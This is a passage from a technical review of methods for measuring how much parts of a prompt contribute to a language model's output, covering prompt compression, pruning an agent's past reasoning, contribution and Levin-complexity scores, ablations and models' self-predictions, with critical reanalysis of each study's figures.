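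Suppose the question is "Who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" In the relevant passage, the question might raise the probability of "Röntgen" from 0.01 to 0.2, for a score of 4.3 bits. An unrelated name in another document might have a probability of 0.001 with or without the question. Its surprisal is 10 bits, so the earlier methods would keep it, but its contrastive score is zero.

The score is closer to a measure of contribution, but it reflects a token's connection with the question rather than its effect on the answer. A document that repeats the words of the question without answering it can score highly. Predictable words also still score low. Since p(x | q, c) can't exceed 1, a token's score can't exceed its surprisal, so "not" in the button example would still get at most 0.04 bits.

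LongLLMLingua also ranks whole documents, by how likely each one makes the question, and discards the lowest-ranked before deleting any tokens. Jiang and colleagues tested it on questions that came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The ranges below cover five positions for that document:

| Prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All documents, complete | 54.1–75.7% |
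| About four times shorter, LongLLMLingua | 71.2–75.0% |
| About four times shorter, LLMLingua | 23.5–30.0% |
| About four times shorter, Selective Context | 19.5–43.8% |
| No documents | 56.1% |

GPT-3.5 performed worse with prompts shortened by methods that ignored the question than it did with no documents. Prompts shortened by LongLLMLingua often worked better than the complete prompt, probably because the method removed distracting material.

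Most of the improvement came from choosing documents. In a milder test that halved the prompt, ranking documents without regard to the question reduced accuracy by 30 to 35 percentage points. Replacing contrastive perplexity with ordinary perplexity at the token level reduced it by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. The experiment therefore strongly supports taking the question into account, but only weakly supports this particular token score. Using the question also means that the method must compress the same documents again for every new question.

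### Code and mathematics prompts

A word's predictability may be a better guide to its contribution in some tasks than in others. Johnson (2026), in *The Perplexity Paradox*, argues that compression suits code better than mathematics. On this account, compression keeps Python keywords such as "def" because they are hard for a language model to predict, but deletes the numbers in word problems because they are predictable, even though the answer depends on them.

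In a comparison of about 600 trials with code and reasoning prompts of similar length, keeping 30% of the tokens gave a quality score of 0.70 for code and 0.10 for reasoning. With 60% kept, both scored at least 0.99. To explain the difference, Johnson measured the perplexity of 723 tokens from both types of prompt:

| Type of token | Number | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
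| Python keywords | 46 | 928,636 | 6,108,486 |
| Content words | 105 | 11,697 | 108,283 |
| Numbers | 54 | 9,195 | 58,973 |

Johnson stresses that the mean perplexity for keywords is 79 times the mean for content words, but a single keyword with a perplexity of about 40 million, among 45 ordinary ones, would produce nearly the same mean and standard deviation. Averaging surprisals would have reduced the effect of such an outlier, which would count as 25 bits instead of 40 million. The difference between numbers and content words is also far too small to distinguish from chance, given how much the values vary.

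The explanation for numbers has a further weakness. In Johnson's example, "The farmer has 15 apples", a model can predict that a number will follow "has", but not which number. If 50 numbers were equally likely, "15" would have a perplexity of 50 and a surprisal of 5.6 bits. The tokens that compression removed had a mean perplexity of only 2.03, so removing a number like this would be unusual. Numbers that repeat an earlier one or follow from a calculation already in the text are more likely to be predictable.

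A larger test on code contradicts the claim that code tolerates moderate compression. Johnson ran 1,800 trials on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with 300 trials at each level:

| Share of tokens kept | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54.7% |
| 70% | 42.7% |
| 60% | 32.3% |
| 50% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 3.7% |

Performance fell steadily from the start. With 60% of the tokens kept, it had already lost about two fifths of its original level.

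The most useful experiment, which comes closer to measuring contribution directly, added the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) to prompts that kept 30–50% of their tokens. Johnson found that the pass rate rose from 5.3% to 39.3%, with 244 trials in each condition, and errors caused by undefined names fell from 86.1% to 6.1%. The signature clearly mattered, but this result fits poorly with the theory because it suggests that compression had removed essential code tokens instead of keeping them. Johnson also didn't report the effect of adding the signature to an uncompressed prompt, so some of the gain may come from information that the original prompt stated less clearly.

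These tests appear to have used LLMLingua-2, a trained classifier that doesn't rank tokens by perplexity. Johnson planned to compare it with the original LLMLingua and Selective Context but reports only the findings expected from those comparisons. The study shows that compression can remove decisive parts of a code prompt, but it doesn't establish that perplexity explains the difference between code and mathematics.

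### Deleting an agent's past reasoning

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. Its prompt includes its earlier reasoning, so the prompt grows at each step. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether entropy could identify which parts of this reasoning to delete.

After each step, their method splits the new reasoning into blocks at blank lines. A second model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads the whole history and computes the entropy of its next-token distribution at each position. The method averages these entropies within each block and replaces the 80% of blocks with the lowest averages with the marker "[SKIP]". It leaves actions and tool results unchanged. Unlike the 2023 methods, it uses this entropy rather than the surprisal of the actual tokens.

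Wang and colleagues ran several versions on a fixed set of 80 tasks, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. The reward is the benchmark's score, from 0 to 1:

| Deletion from past reasoning | Average reward | Reduction in total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.627 | – |
| Blocks with low entropy, scored with full history | 0.738 | 17.0% |
| Blocks with low entropy, scored without earlier steps | 0.711 | 67.5% |
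| All reasoning | 0.718 | 62.9% |
| Random 5–40% of tokens | 0.676–0.680 | 43.8–60.3% |

Deleting all the agent's reasoning produced 0.091 of the 0.111 improvement over no deletion, or about 82%. The full entropy ranking added only 0.020, and the agent used more than twice as many tokens as with complete deletion. Scoring the blocks without earlier steps did slightly worse than complete deletion. The full ranking beat complete deletion by 9.5 points out of 100 on web tasks and 4.6 on security, but did worse on code and office work.

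Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these rewards, so the 0.020 could easily be chance. The random deletions aren't comparable, because they removed scattered tokens instead of whole blocks, and at most 40% of the tokens. A fair test of the ranking would delete a random 80% of blocks, or the 80% with the highest entropy. Most of the gain came without any ranking, and the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking added anything.

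Even the gain from deletion looks less certain on the full benchmark of 260 tasks, where entropy-based deletion raised the average reward only from 0.699 to 0.718. The reward rose on 102 tasks, fell on 82 and stayed the same on 76. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. The average rose by 0.229 on security tasks but fell in the other three subjects.

Deleting a random 10% of reasoning tokens reduced the agent's total input by 60.5%, but deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. A deletion can change the agent's next action and every step after it, so the effect of reasoning tokens on one next-token distribution may be a poor measure of their contribution to the whole task.

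Smaller controlled tests suggest that the value of past reasoning depends on whether its conclusions are available elsewhere. In one set of tests, deleting only the latest reasoning reduced the score from 0.872 to 0.760. In another, the agent had already written the relevant code to a file, and clearing its later reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759. Entropy doesn't directly measure this redundancy, so deleting predictable blocks may remove a conclusion that exists nowhere else while keeping a surprising one that is safe to delete because the agent has saved it.

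## The value of a prompt to a model that reasons before it answers

A person who writes with a language model may need to know how much of the finished text came from the prompt, for instance when claiming authorship. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, answer this with a contribution score:

φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Here x is the person's input and y is the output. I(y) is the output's surprisal without any input, and I(y | x) is its surprisal given x. The numerator is the likelihood gain, which has the form of pointwise mutual information, and φ is the share of the output's surprisal that the input removes. If an abstract has a surprisal of 400 bits without any input and 160 bits given the author's summary, the summary contributed 60%.

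To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had language models polish the full text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order for every kind of text. The order also held when Llama 3 or Mixtral scored text from commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

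The score also agreed with human judges on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and told the judges to define contribution as the share of the output's information that the person provided. The agreement shows that the score tracks this quantity, but the judges might have defined contribution differently without that instruction.

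The score depends on the output as well as the input. It fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title or wrote at a higher temperature. Two instructions meant to inflate it, "Always choose words you rarely use" and "Mimic human writing", had little effect. But Xie and colleagues note that asking a model to repeat a supplied text gives a score of nearly 100%. The score would be the same if the person had copied that text from somebody else. The researchers warn that the score measures information and should not be equated with creativity or originality.

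One method estimates the least that a person must have contributed when the input is unknown. It assumes that a plausible prompt would lower the output's average surprisal per token to a threshold, set at about 0.55 for Llama 3. A text that averages 2 without a prompt then has a minimum contribution of 1 − 0.55/2, or about 73%. A text that averages 0.5 gets −10%, which is interpreted as little or no necessary contribution.

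### Answers that depend on a chain of thought

The contribution score assumes that the model writes its output straight after reading the prompt. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and only then answers. The answer's probability is therefore an average over all the chains the model might write:

p(y | x) = E[p(y | x, h)]

where h is a chain of thought and E is the average over chains sampled with prompt x.

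The answer's probability before any reasoning is a poor guide to its probability afterward, although measuring it would avoid the average. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped Qwen 2.5 3B after each step of its reasoning on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which studies puzzles with several valid solutions, similarly found that models commit to a final solution gradually over much of the reasoning, with a jump when they first try an assignment.

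Measuring the answer's probability after the full chain of reasoning also misses any reduction in the amount of reasoning needed. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and a hint lets it reach the same probability after 500. The likelihood gain and the contribution score are both zero, although the hint cut the reasoning by seven eighths.

### Adding the cost of thinking

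*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) puts probability and computation on one scale. The idea comes from Leonid Levin, who in 1973 measured the complexity of a string by the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) explains why the measure uses the logarithm. A systematic search through all programs finds one of length ℓ bits and running time τ in at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore doubles this limit, as does doubling its running time.

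Pass replaces the program's length with the surprisal of the answer. For one chain of thought h, the "realized-thought Levin complexity" of answer y is

C(y | x, h) = minₜ [−log₂ p(y | x, hₜ) + log₂ κ(t)]

where hₜ is the first t tokens of the chain and κ(t) is the cost of the computation up to that point. To compute it, the researcher cuts the chain after every possible number of tokens, inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, and reads off the probability of the fixed answer. The complexity is the lowest total over all these stopping points.

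Surprisal can approximate program length because a string of random bits determines which tokens a model samples. Pass treats such a string as the program and proves that the shortest one that forces a given answer is less than two bits longer than the answer's surprisal.

The figures below are an invented example with three possible stopping points.

| | Cost 100 | Cost 400 | Cost 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
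| Probability of the right answer, without hint | 1/1,024 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Total, without hint | 16.6 bits | 12.6 bits | 13.6 bits |
| Probability of the right answer, with hint | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total, with hint | 7.6 bits | 8.8 bits | 10.8 bits |

Without the hint, the best stopping point is at 400 units of compute, where the total is 4 + 8.6 = 12.6 bits. With the hint, it is at 100 units, where the total is 1 + 6.6 = 7.6 bits. The hint is worth 5 bits. Three come from raising the probability from 1/16 to 1/2, and two come from cutting the compute to a quarter.

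These bits also measure the saving in expected compute. If each attempt takes 400 units of compute and succeeds one time in 16, reaching the answer takes 6,400 units on average. If each attempt takes 100 units and succeeds half the time, the average falls to 200, a 32-fold (2⁵) saving, or 5 bits.

That saving measures how hard a known answer is to reproduce, not how much less work the problem would take to solve. In the repeated attempts that Pass defines, the model reuses the same chain of thought, cut at the same place, and resamples only the answer. Choosing the best place to cut also requires knowing the answer in advance.

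Some evidence suggests that it is often better to stop a model's reasoning before the end of the chain. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models kept over 90% of their correct answers when given only the first 75% of their reasoning, and about three quarters when given the first half. Cutting the chain short also corrected some wrong answers.

A related measure has had some success at predicting difficulty. Hernández-Orallo creates puzzles that ask for the next items in a sequence, such as a list of Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The measure adds the surprisal of a short description of the rule, given the items shown, to the logarithm of the number of tokens a model needs to apply the rule. It had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve language models. The measure uses the surprisal of the rule instead of the answer, so the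 result supports the general trade-off between bits and time more than Pass's formula.

### Summarising many chains

The complexity of an answer differs from one chain of thought to the next. Pass samples many chains, computes the answer's complexity for each, and takes the median. The value of a prompt is the median complexity without the prompt minus the median complexity with it.

The median is used because a few lucky chains can dominate an average. If 999 in every 1,000 chains give the right answer a probability of one in a million, and the remaining chain contains the key idea and raises it to 0.9, the average probability is about 0.0009, or 900 times the median. A researcher who samples 64 chains has a 94% chance of drawing no lucky chains and greatly underestimating the average.

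Medians, unlike averages, also preserve the relationship between complexity and cost. The median cost is 2 to the power of the median complexity, so a prompt value of b bits means that the median cost is 2^b times higher without the prompt.

Any other quantile works the same way. The 0.2 quantile, for example, is the complexity that the easiest fifth of chains don't exceed. If a prompt helps only some of the chains, its value at this quantile can differ from its value at the median.

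Pass proves that a moderate number of samples is enough to place the estimate between two nearby quantiles of the true distribution. With 64 chains per condition, the bound gives at least 95% confidence that both estimated medians lie between roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. If chains vary a lot in difficulty, that range can still cover several bits.

### The experiment on school mathematics

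Pass tried the measure on twelve GSM8K problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. They were the first twelve problems in a random sample of 100 to have reference solutions of at least three steps, and the first step served as the hint. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer than that on the third. The answer is the three-day total, 1,300, and the hint is the calculation of the second day's count, 600.

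The model wrote 64 chains of thought for each problem with the hint and 64 without it. Pass placed the hint in the model's own thinking, as if the model had already written it. In a preliminary comparison, the hint had much less effect in the user's turn, perhaps because the model treated it as a claim to check. The experiment therefore measures the value of a completed reasoning step, which may differ from the value of the same words typed by a user.

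The results depend on how Pass counts computation. By default, it counts 1 unit for each token the model reads and 32 for each token it writes, including its thinking, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. A second version counts the thinking at the reading rate, as though it were already written and the model only had to read it.

In a hypothetical example, a question has 100 tokens and its answer has five, including the end marker. Adding a 25-token hint cuts the reasoning from 200 tokens to 100 without changing the answer's probability.

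| | Cost without hint | Cost with hint | Value of hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking charged as writing | 6,692 | 3,517 | 0.93 bits |
| Thinking charged as reading | 461 | 386 | 0.26 bits |

Under the second version, a hint loses most of its value if it only saves time, but it keeps any value that comes from making the answer more likely. Pass uses the comparison to separate the first effect, acceleration, from the second, steering.

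When thinking was counted as writing, the hint had a positive value at all three reported quantiles (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) in six of the twelve problems. In several of these, the value was close to zero under the second version, which suggests that the hint had accelerated the model. In others, a substantial advantage remained, which suggests that the hint had steered the model towards the answer.

In five of the six problems, the hint made the right answer less likely before the model had done any reasoning of its own, and in the sixth it helped only slightly. A likelihood gain measured at that point, or the contribution score, would have counted the hint as harmful in those five. But with the hint, the model needed less reasoning to reach a high probability for the right answer. Because Pass selected the six problems for their positive values, they show that such reversals happen but can't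 be used to estimate how often.

On the other six problems, the hint hurt, made little difference, or had a mixed effect. On several, it helped at some quantiles and hurt at others. So a correct step towards the solution did not reliably help this model, even on easy problems.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result from giving a model progressively longer portions of a worked chain of reasoning. In 68–75% of problems, success with one portion did not guarantee success with the next longer one. The paper suggests that the extra steps can distract the model, and that a few pivotal steps matter more than the total amount of reasoning.

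Pass calls the experiment an illustration, not a general evaluation of hints on GSM8K. It uses one small model and problems from GSM8K's training set, which the model may have seen before. The comparison also lacks a control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint. This matters because the first few tokens of a response can have a large effect whatever they mean. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Olmo 3 7B scored 76.6% on a set of mathematics problems when its response began with a paragraph break, but 33–47% when one random token followed the break. Part of the effect of Pass's hints might likewise come from how they open the chain of thought.

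### Search cost and rare successes

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) measure a prompt's value by the time it saves on tasks with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Proof checkers and software tests are examples. With a verifier, a model could eventually solve any solvable problem by trying every possible answer, so information is useful only because it makes the search faster.

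For one particular chain of thought h and prompt x, they give the formula

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | x))

where ℓ is surprisal in bits. The exponent is a likelihood gain, this time of the reasoning instead of the answer. Ten bits of useful information make the search about 1,000 times faster. If the prompt is a complete plan, the search takes only as long as carrying out the plan.

Several different chains may lead to a correct answer, so Achille and Soatto also define a cost that includes them all. Let F(t) be the probability that the model finds a verified answer within t steps. If it starts again after every t steps, it needs 1/F(t) attempts on average, which take t/F(t) steps in total. The search cost is the lowest such total:

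search cost = minₜ t / F(t)

A standard restart schedule doesn't require knowing the best value of t, and it uses this much computation to within a logarithmic factor.

The average time of a single run would be a much worse measure. A model that finishes in 100 steps 99% of the time and otherwise runs forever has an infinite average time, even though its search cost is only 100/0.99, or about 101 steps.

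A prompt's value could then be the logarithm of the ratio of the search cost without the prompt to the search cost with it. Pass rejects this definition because the search cost can depend on very rare successes, and estimating it may require exponentially many samples. If one chain in a million finds a proof within 10,000 tokens and the others never do, the search cost is 10 billion tokens. A researcher who ran 100,000 chains would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success.

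This is a strong objection to estimating the search cost, but a much weaker one to defining value by it. The median has its own problem, since it can stay the same when a hint shortens fewer than half of the chains. Suppose that without a hint, every chain reaches a verified answer after 6,400 tokens. With the hint, 40% of chains need only 200 tokens and the rest still need 6,400, so the median is unchanged.

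| Measure | Without hint | With hint | Value of hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 quantile | 6,400 | 200 | 5 bits |
| Median | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Search cost | 6,400 | 500 | 3.7 bits |

The hint has no value at the median, yet anyone who can restart the model would use far fewer tokens by giving up after 200 and trying again. The median also fails if fewer than half of the chains ever reach a verified answer, because the median token count is then infinite and the prompt's value is undefined. This will often happen on problems the model usually gets wrong, where a good hint would matter most. A lower quantile avoids this only if enough chains succeed.

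The two approaches are closely related. Pass, who credits Achille with the observation, shows that adding log₂(1/δ) to the complexity at quantile δ and minimising over δ gives the logarithm of the search cost. In the example with the hint, the minimum is at δ = 0.4, where log₂ 200 + log₂ 2.5 equals log₂ 500. As a compromise, Pass suggests minimising over a short fixed list of quantiles, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which takes some account of uncommon successes without letting the result depend on one chain in a million.

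### Choosing the target text

All these values are relative to a target, and a badly chosen target can make a worthless prompt look very valuable. In an example from Pass, a model can prove a theorem without help, but the target is the proof followed by random text. A prompt containing that random text looks very valuable because the model can copy it, even though it doesn't help with the proof.

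With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each random token has a surprisal of about 17 bits without the prompt and almost none with it. Twenty of them would give the prompt a value of about 340 bits, although it contributed nothing to the proof. Without the prompt, the model couldn't work out the random tokens however long it thought. The contribution score of Xie and colleagues has the same weakness. If the proof has a surprisal of 500 bits, adding the random tokens raises the prompt's score from zero to 40%.

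Pass argues that the measure is working as intended, since the prompt does make the padded text that much easier to reproduce. The mistake is to count the padding as part of the result. One remedy is to reduce the result to a standard form before scoring it. In the GSM8K experiment, the target was only the final number, in a fixed position after the word "ANSWER", so the wording of the solution could not affect the score.

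Short targets are also a problem because the model may be able to guess them. For example, a model might need 1,000 tokens of reasoning to reliably answer a 100-token yes/no question. Under the default charges, answering at once takes 196 units and is right half the time, so the expected total is 392. Reasoning first takes over 32,000. The minimum over stopping points is therefore the total for guessing. A hint that cut the reasoning to 100 tokens would get almost no credit, because reasoning would still take about 3,400 units, far more than guessing. The problem is smaller for GSM8K, where the answer could be any number.

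Using a verifier solves the problems of both padding and guessing. The target becomes the verdict "accepted", which the verifier gives only when the model's reasoning contains a complete valid proof, or whatever else the task demands. The formula then no longer includes the answer's probability, only the compute needed to reach an accepted result. If the median compute is 6,400 without a prompt and 800 with it, the prompt is worth 3 bits. This version also needs no log-probabilities. But it treats all accepted results equally, so a prompt that leads to an unusually elegant proof scores no higher than one that leads to a clumsy proof with the same compute.

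Poems and essays have neither a standard form nor a verifier, so Pass suggests having a language model rewrite the text while preserving its meaning, then scoring the rewrite. The rewriting would keep a real idea but might remove random padding. Pass leaves the details and testing to future work. The scores would presumably depend on which model did the rewriting.

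## Whether these scores explain what the model did

If removing a sentence from a prompt changes the output, then the output depended on that sentence, at least for that prompt and that way of removing it. An ablation score shows this dependence, although some of the measured change may occur because the altered prompt is out of distribution for the model. The score doesn't show how the sentence affected the output, and the same sentence might have no effect in another prompt.

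Suppose a prompt describes a patient with a throat infection and includes the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin." The model recommends azithromycin, a common alternative, with probability 0.9. Without the sentence, the probability is 0.2, so the sentence has a likelihood gain of 2.2 bits. The model may have used the fact that the allergy rules out penicillin. Or it may have responded to the word "penicillin" appearing near "allergic", regardless of what the sentence meant.

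Changing the sentence to "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" can separate these explanations, which deleting it can't do. If the probability of azithromycin then falls to about 0.2, the model was using the meaning of the sentence, but if it stays near 0.9, the model was responding to the words alone.

### Words that models call irrelevant

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared a word's measured effect with the model's own assessment of the word. They had two Qwen 3.5 models and two Gemma 3 models write chains of thought for questions from GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). For each word in a chain, they removed one earlier word at a time and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the removed word.

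They call the removed word a pivot if its removal changes which token is most likely to come next. They showed the same model the problem and its reasoning, with the pivot marked, and asked whether deleting the marked word would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes, but the Qwen models answered no for 31.3–79.7% of pivots, depending on the model and the dataset, and the Gemma models for 10.7–46.4%. Larger models were not consistently better.

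These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models answer yes about words that have no effect. If 2% of earlier words were pivots, a model that always answered no would be right 98% of the time, even though it was wrong about every pivot. Jiang and colleagues asked only about words that had an effect, so the rates don't show whether a model can tell pivots from other words.

Outside judges also disagreed with the measurements. On GSM8K, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and human annotators the same question. The judges' answers matched the models' own fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The effects of these words seem hard for any reader to see in the text, so the models' denials are only weak evidence of a special lack of self-knowledge.

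In a separate check, three of the paper's authors rated 150 pivots that the smaller Qwen model had denied, and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning step. Only one author rated each word, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The ratings support the claim that most of these words carry little relevant meaning, but a word can be superfluous to an argument and still affect the next token.

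In a second test, Jiang and colleagues deleted words from the prompt one at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability per token of the whole response. If it changed by at least 0.1 nats, they asked the model whether its response depended on the deleted word. The models denied depending on 9.1–68.0% of these words. In this test, however, the question included the advice that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, so some of the denials may just repeat that advice. The models usually denied a smaller share of words at higher thresholds. For the smaller Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the rate fell from 68.0% at 0.1 nats to 29.4% at 0.5, although only 17 words met the higher threshold.

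### Steering or a near tie

In the paper's main example, the smaller Qwen model has written "While they are not a". The most likely next word is "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant", at 12.1%. Removing the word "and" that appears 17 words earlier lowers "complete" to 8.5% and leaves "significant" unchanged, so "significant" becomes the most likely next word.

The effect is real but modest. The log-probability of "complete" falls by 0.76 bits, and a fall of 0.25 bits would have been enough to change the top choice. If the model sampled its words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, it would write something other than "complete" about 86% of the time even with "and" in place.

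Like accuracy, the top choice changes only when a probability crosses a threshold, so a small shift can cause a flip when a much larger one doesn't. Two invented cases with two possible tokens show the difference:

| | Near tie | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| First token, before → after removal | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.95 → 0.55 |
| Second token, before → after removal | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.45 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0003 bits | 0.17 bits |
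| Pivot? | Yes | No |

The removal in the second case has about 600 times the divergence of the removal in the first, but only the first counts as a pivot. Jiang and colleagues compute the divergence, but their definition of a pivot sets no minimum for it.

When the top two tokens are nearly tied, many other small edits would probably have flipped the choice too, so the flip shows that the choice was fragile more than it shows the influence of one particular word. Showing that the word steered the model requires further evidence, such as a larger change than removing a typical word causes, or a change that carries through to the final answer.

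### Suppressing a word the model calls irrelevant

Jiang and colleagues did follow some effects through to the final answer, in an experiment meant to improve accuracy. The model first answers a question normally. The program then ranks the prompt words by how much deleting each one changes the log-probability of that response. It prompts the model to classify each word's relevance, in ranked order, until one is classified as irrelevant. The program then suppresses that word and has the model answer again.

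To suppress a word, the program sets its keys and values to zero. Later tokens use these internal vectors to get information about the word through attention. The word keeps its position, and any information it has already passed to other words in the prompt remains.

The method raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K by 8.9 percentage points, the largest gain in the study. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gain was 3.9 points for that model and 1.1 to 1.5 for the other three. When the researchers sampled answers at random on 300 GSM8K questions, instead of always taking the most likely token, the 8.9-point gain shrank to 5.5. They also tried suppressing other words:

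| Word suppressed | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Most influential word, whatever the model's verdict | 44.2% |
| Most influential word that the model calls relevant | 71.7% |
| Most influential word that the model calls irrelevant | 81.2% |
| Another word that it calls irrelevant, chosen at random | 75.6% |
| Least influential word that it calls irrelevant | 74.5% |

The gap between 44.2% and 81.2%, which Jiang and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's verdicts, seems to have another cause. The model calls the most influential word on each question either relevant or irrelevant, so if every condition used the same list of words, each error in the second row would also appear in the third or fourth. The second row's error rate could then be at most 47.1%, the sum of the other two rows' rates (28.3% and 18.8%), but it is 55.8%, so the lists must have differed. Jiang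 and colleagues mention a guard that protects numbers from suppression. Applying it in only some conditions would explain the gap, since an arithmetic problem is hard to solve with a number missing.

The last three rows make a better comparison. Suppressing an influential "irrelevant" word helped more than suppressing a random one, which suggests that the influence score adds information to the model's verdict.

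It is less clear that the suppressed words were distractions. Over all five benchmarks, the most frequently suppressed words included "sentences", "at", "then" and "final", which came from the instructions about how to answer. Words such as "concise" and "short" also appeared. These words are unrelated to the arithmetic, but they affect how a model writes out its solution. Weakening a limit on length could raise accuracy by allowing more reasoning. In a timing test on five questions per model, the second response took about as long as the first. This counts against that explanation, but five questions are too few to exclude it.

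Suppressing an influential word sometimes changed the solution, but more often it changed only the wording. On the GSM8K questions where the program suppressed a word, the smaller Qwen model's final answer changed 23.0% of the time. It went from wrong to right in 13.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.6%, and the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. A language model acting as judge found a substantive change in the reasoning in 29.4% of cases.

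### Asking a model which part mattered

Single words may be an unfair test of self-knowledge, since the effect of a word like "and" is hard to predict. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests larger parts of the prompt in one of its benchmark's nine tasks. A language model divides each prompt into three components. The researchers remove each one in turn and record how often the tested model's answer changes. They then ask that model which removal would change its answer most.

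One question asked how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece puzzle, and ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples. The results of the removals were:

| Component removed | Answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
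| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

When asked which component mattered most, Claude chose the instruction to give a smaller number and explained that this would push its answer below 1. The explanation is plausible, but it describes something the model didn't do. With the request for hours removed, the model did follow the instruction in one sample, answering 30 instead of 60. The instruction's score of zero therefore applies only to the original prompt.

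Six commercial models had an average score of 0.812 on this task, which sounds high. By default, however, Zeng and colleagues sample one answer per prompt, so each removal either changes the answer or doesn't, and they accept any component that ties for first place. If no removal changes the answer, every choice is correct. They therefore also report skill, which is the score minus what a model would get by always naming the same position. The figures for three open models are close to zero before training:

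| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.026 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| After training on this task | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.137 |
| After training on a mixture of tasks | −0.018 | 0.041 | 0.102 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched the models' measured behaviour, helped two of the three models, but Llama still did no better than a constant answer. Some of the improvement has little to do with self-knowledge, since GPT-OSS improved just as much on this task (to 0.138) after training only to predict how often some feature would appear in its output.

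Zeng and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the overall improvement from mixed training between better answers and answers in a readable format. Better answers accounted for 38% of the improvement in GPT-OSS, 45% in Llama and 88% in Qwen.

The models also did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models could. In a task about how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But when the researchers paired Qwen with GPT-OSS, each was better at predicting its own behaviour.

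Commercial models also mispredicted the effect of edits whose meaning was obvious. In one problem, Alex's weight works out to 498 pounds, and the researchers added a note that the recorded weight was 497. GPT-5.5 changed its final answer to fit the note in nine of ten samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, yet both predicted that the note would make no difference. Asking a model which parts of a prompt matter can suggest which ones to test, but it is a poor substitute for removing them.

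### Misleading instructions and random labels

Part of a prompt can also have a large effect for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned the task from a few examples about as fast with many of the irrelevant or misleading prompts as with good ones.

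In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a prompt's worked examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, this barely reduced accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions. The examples still helped, mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

The models depended on the worked examples but learned little from the pairing of questions with correct answers. Of the two edits, only scrambling the labels while keeping the examples shows this. An ablation that deleted the examples would have shown the dependence, but readers would naturally have attributed it to the correct pairings.

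### The value of a description, counted in examples

Those results are for models from 2022. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, tested how well newer models use what a description states. They measured a description's value as the number of extra worked examples that would reduce a model's error by as much as the description does.

In their tests on language models, a prompt lists some numbers and asks for the next one. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and an unknown mean. A description adds information about the mean, for instance that it was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. The best prediction is then

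(c × m + n × ȳ) / (c + n), with c = 60² / τ²

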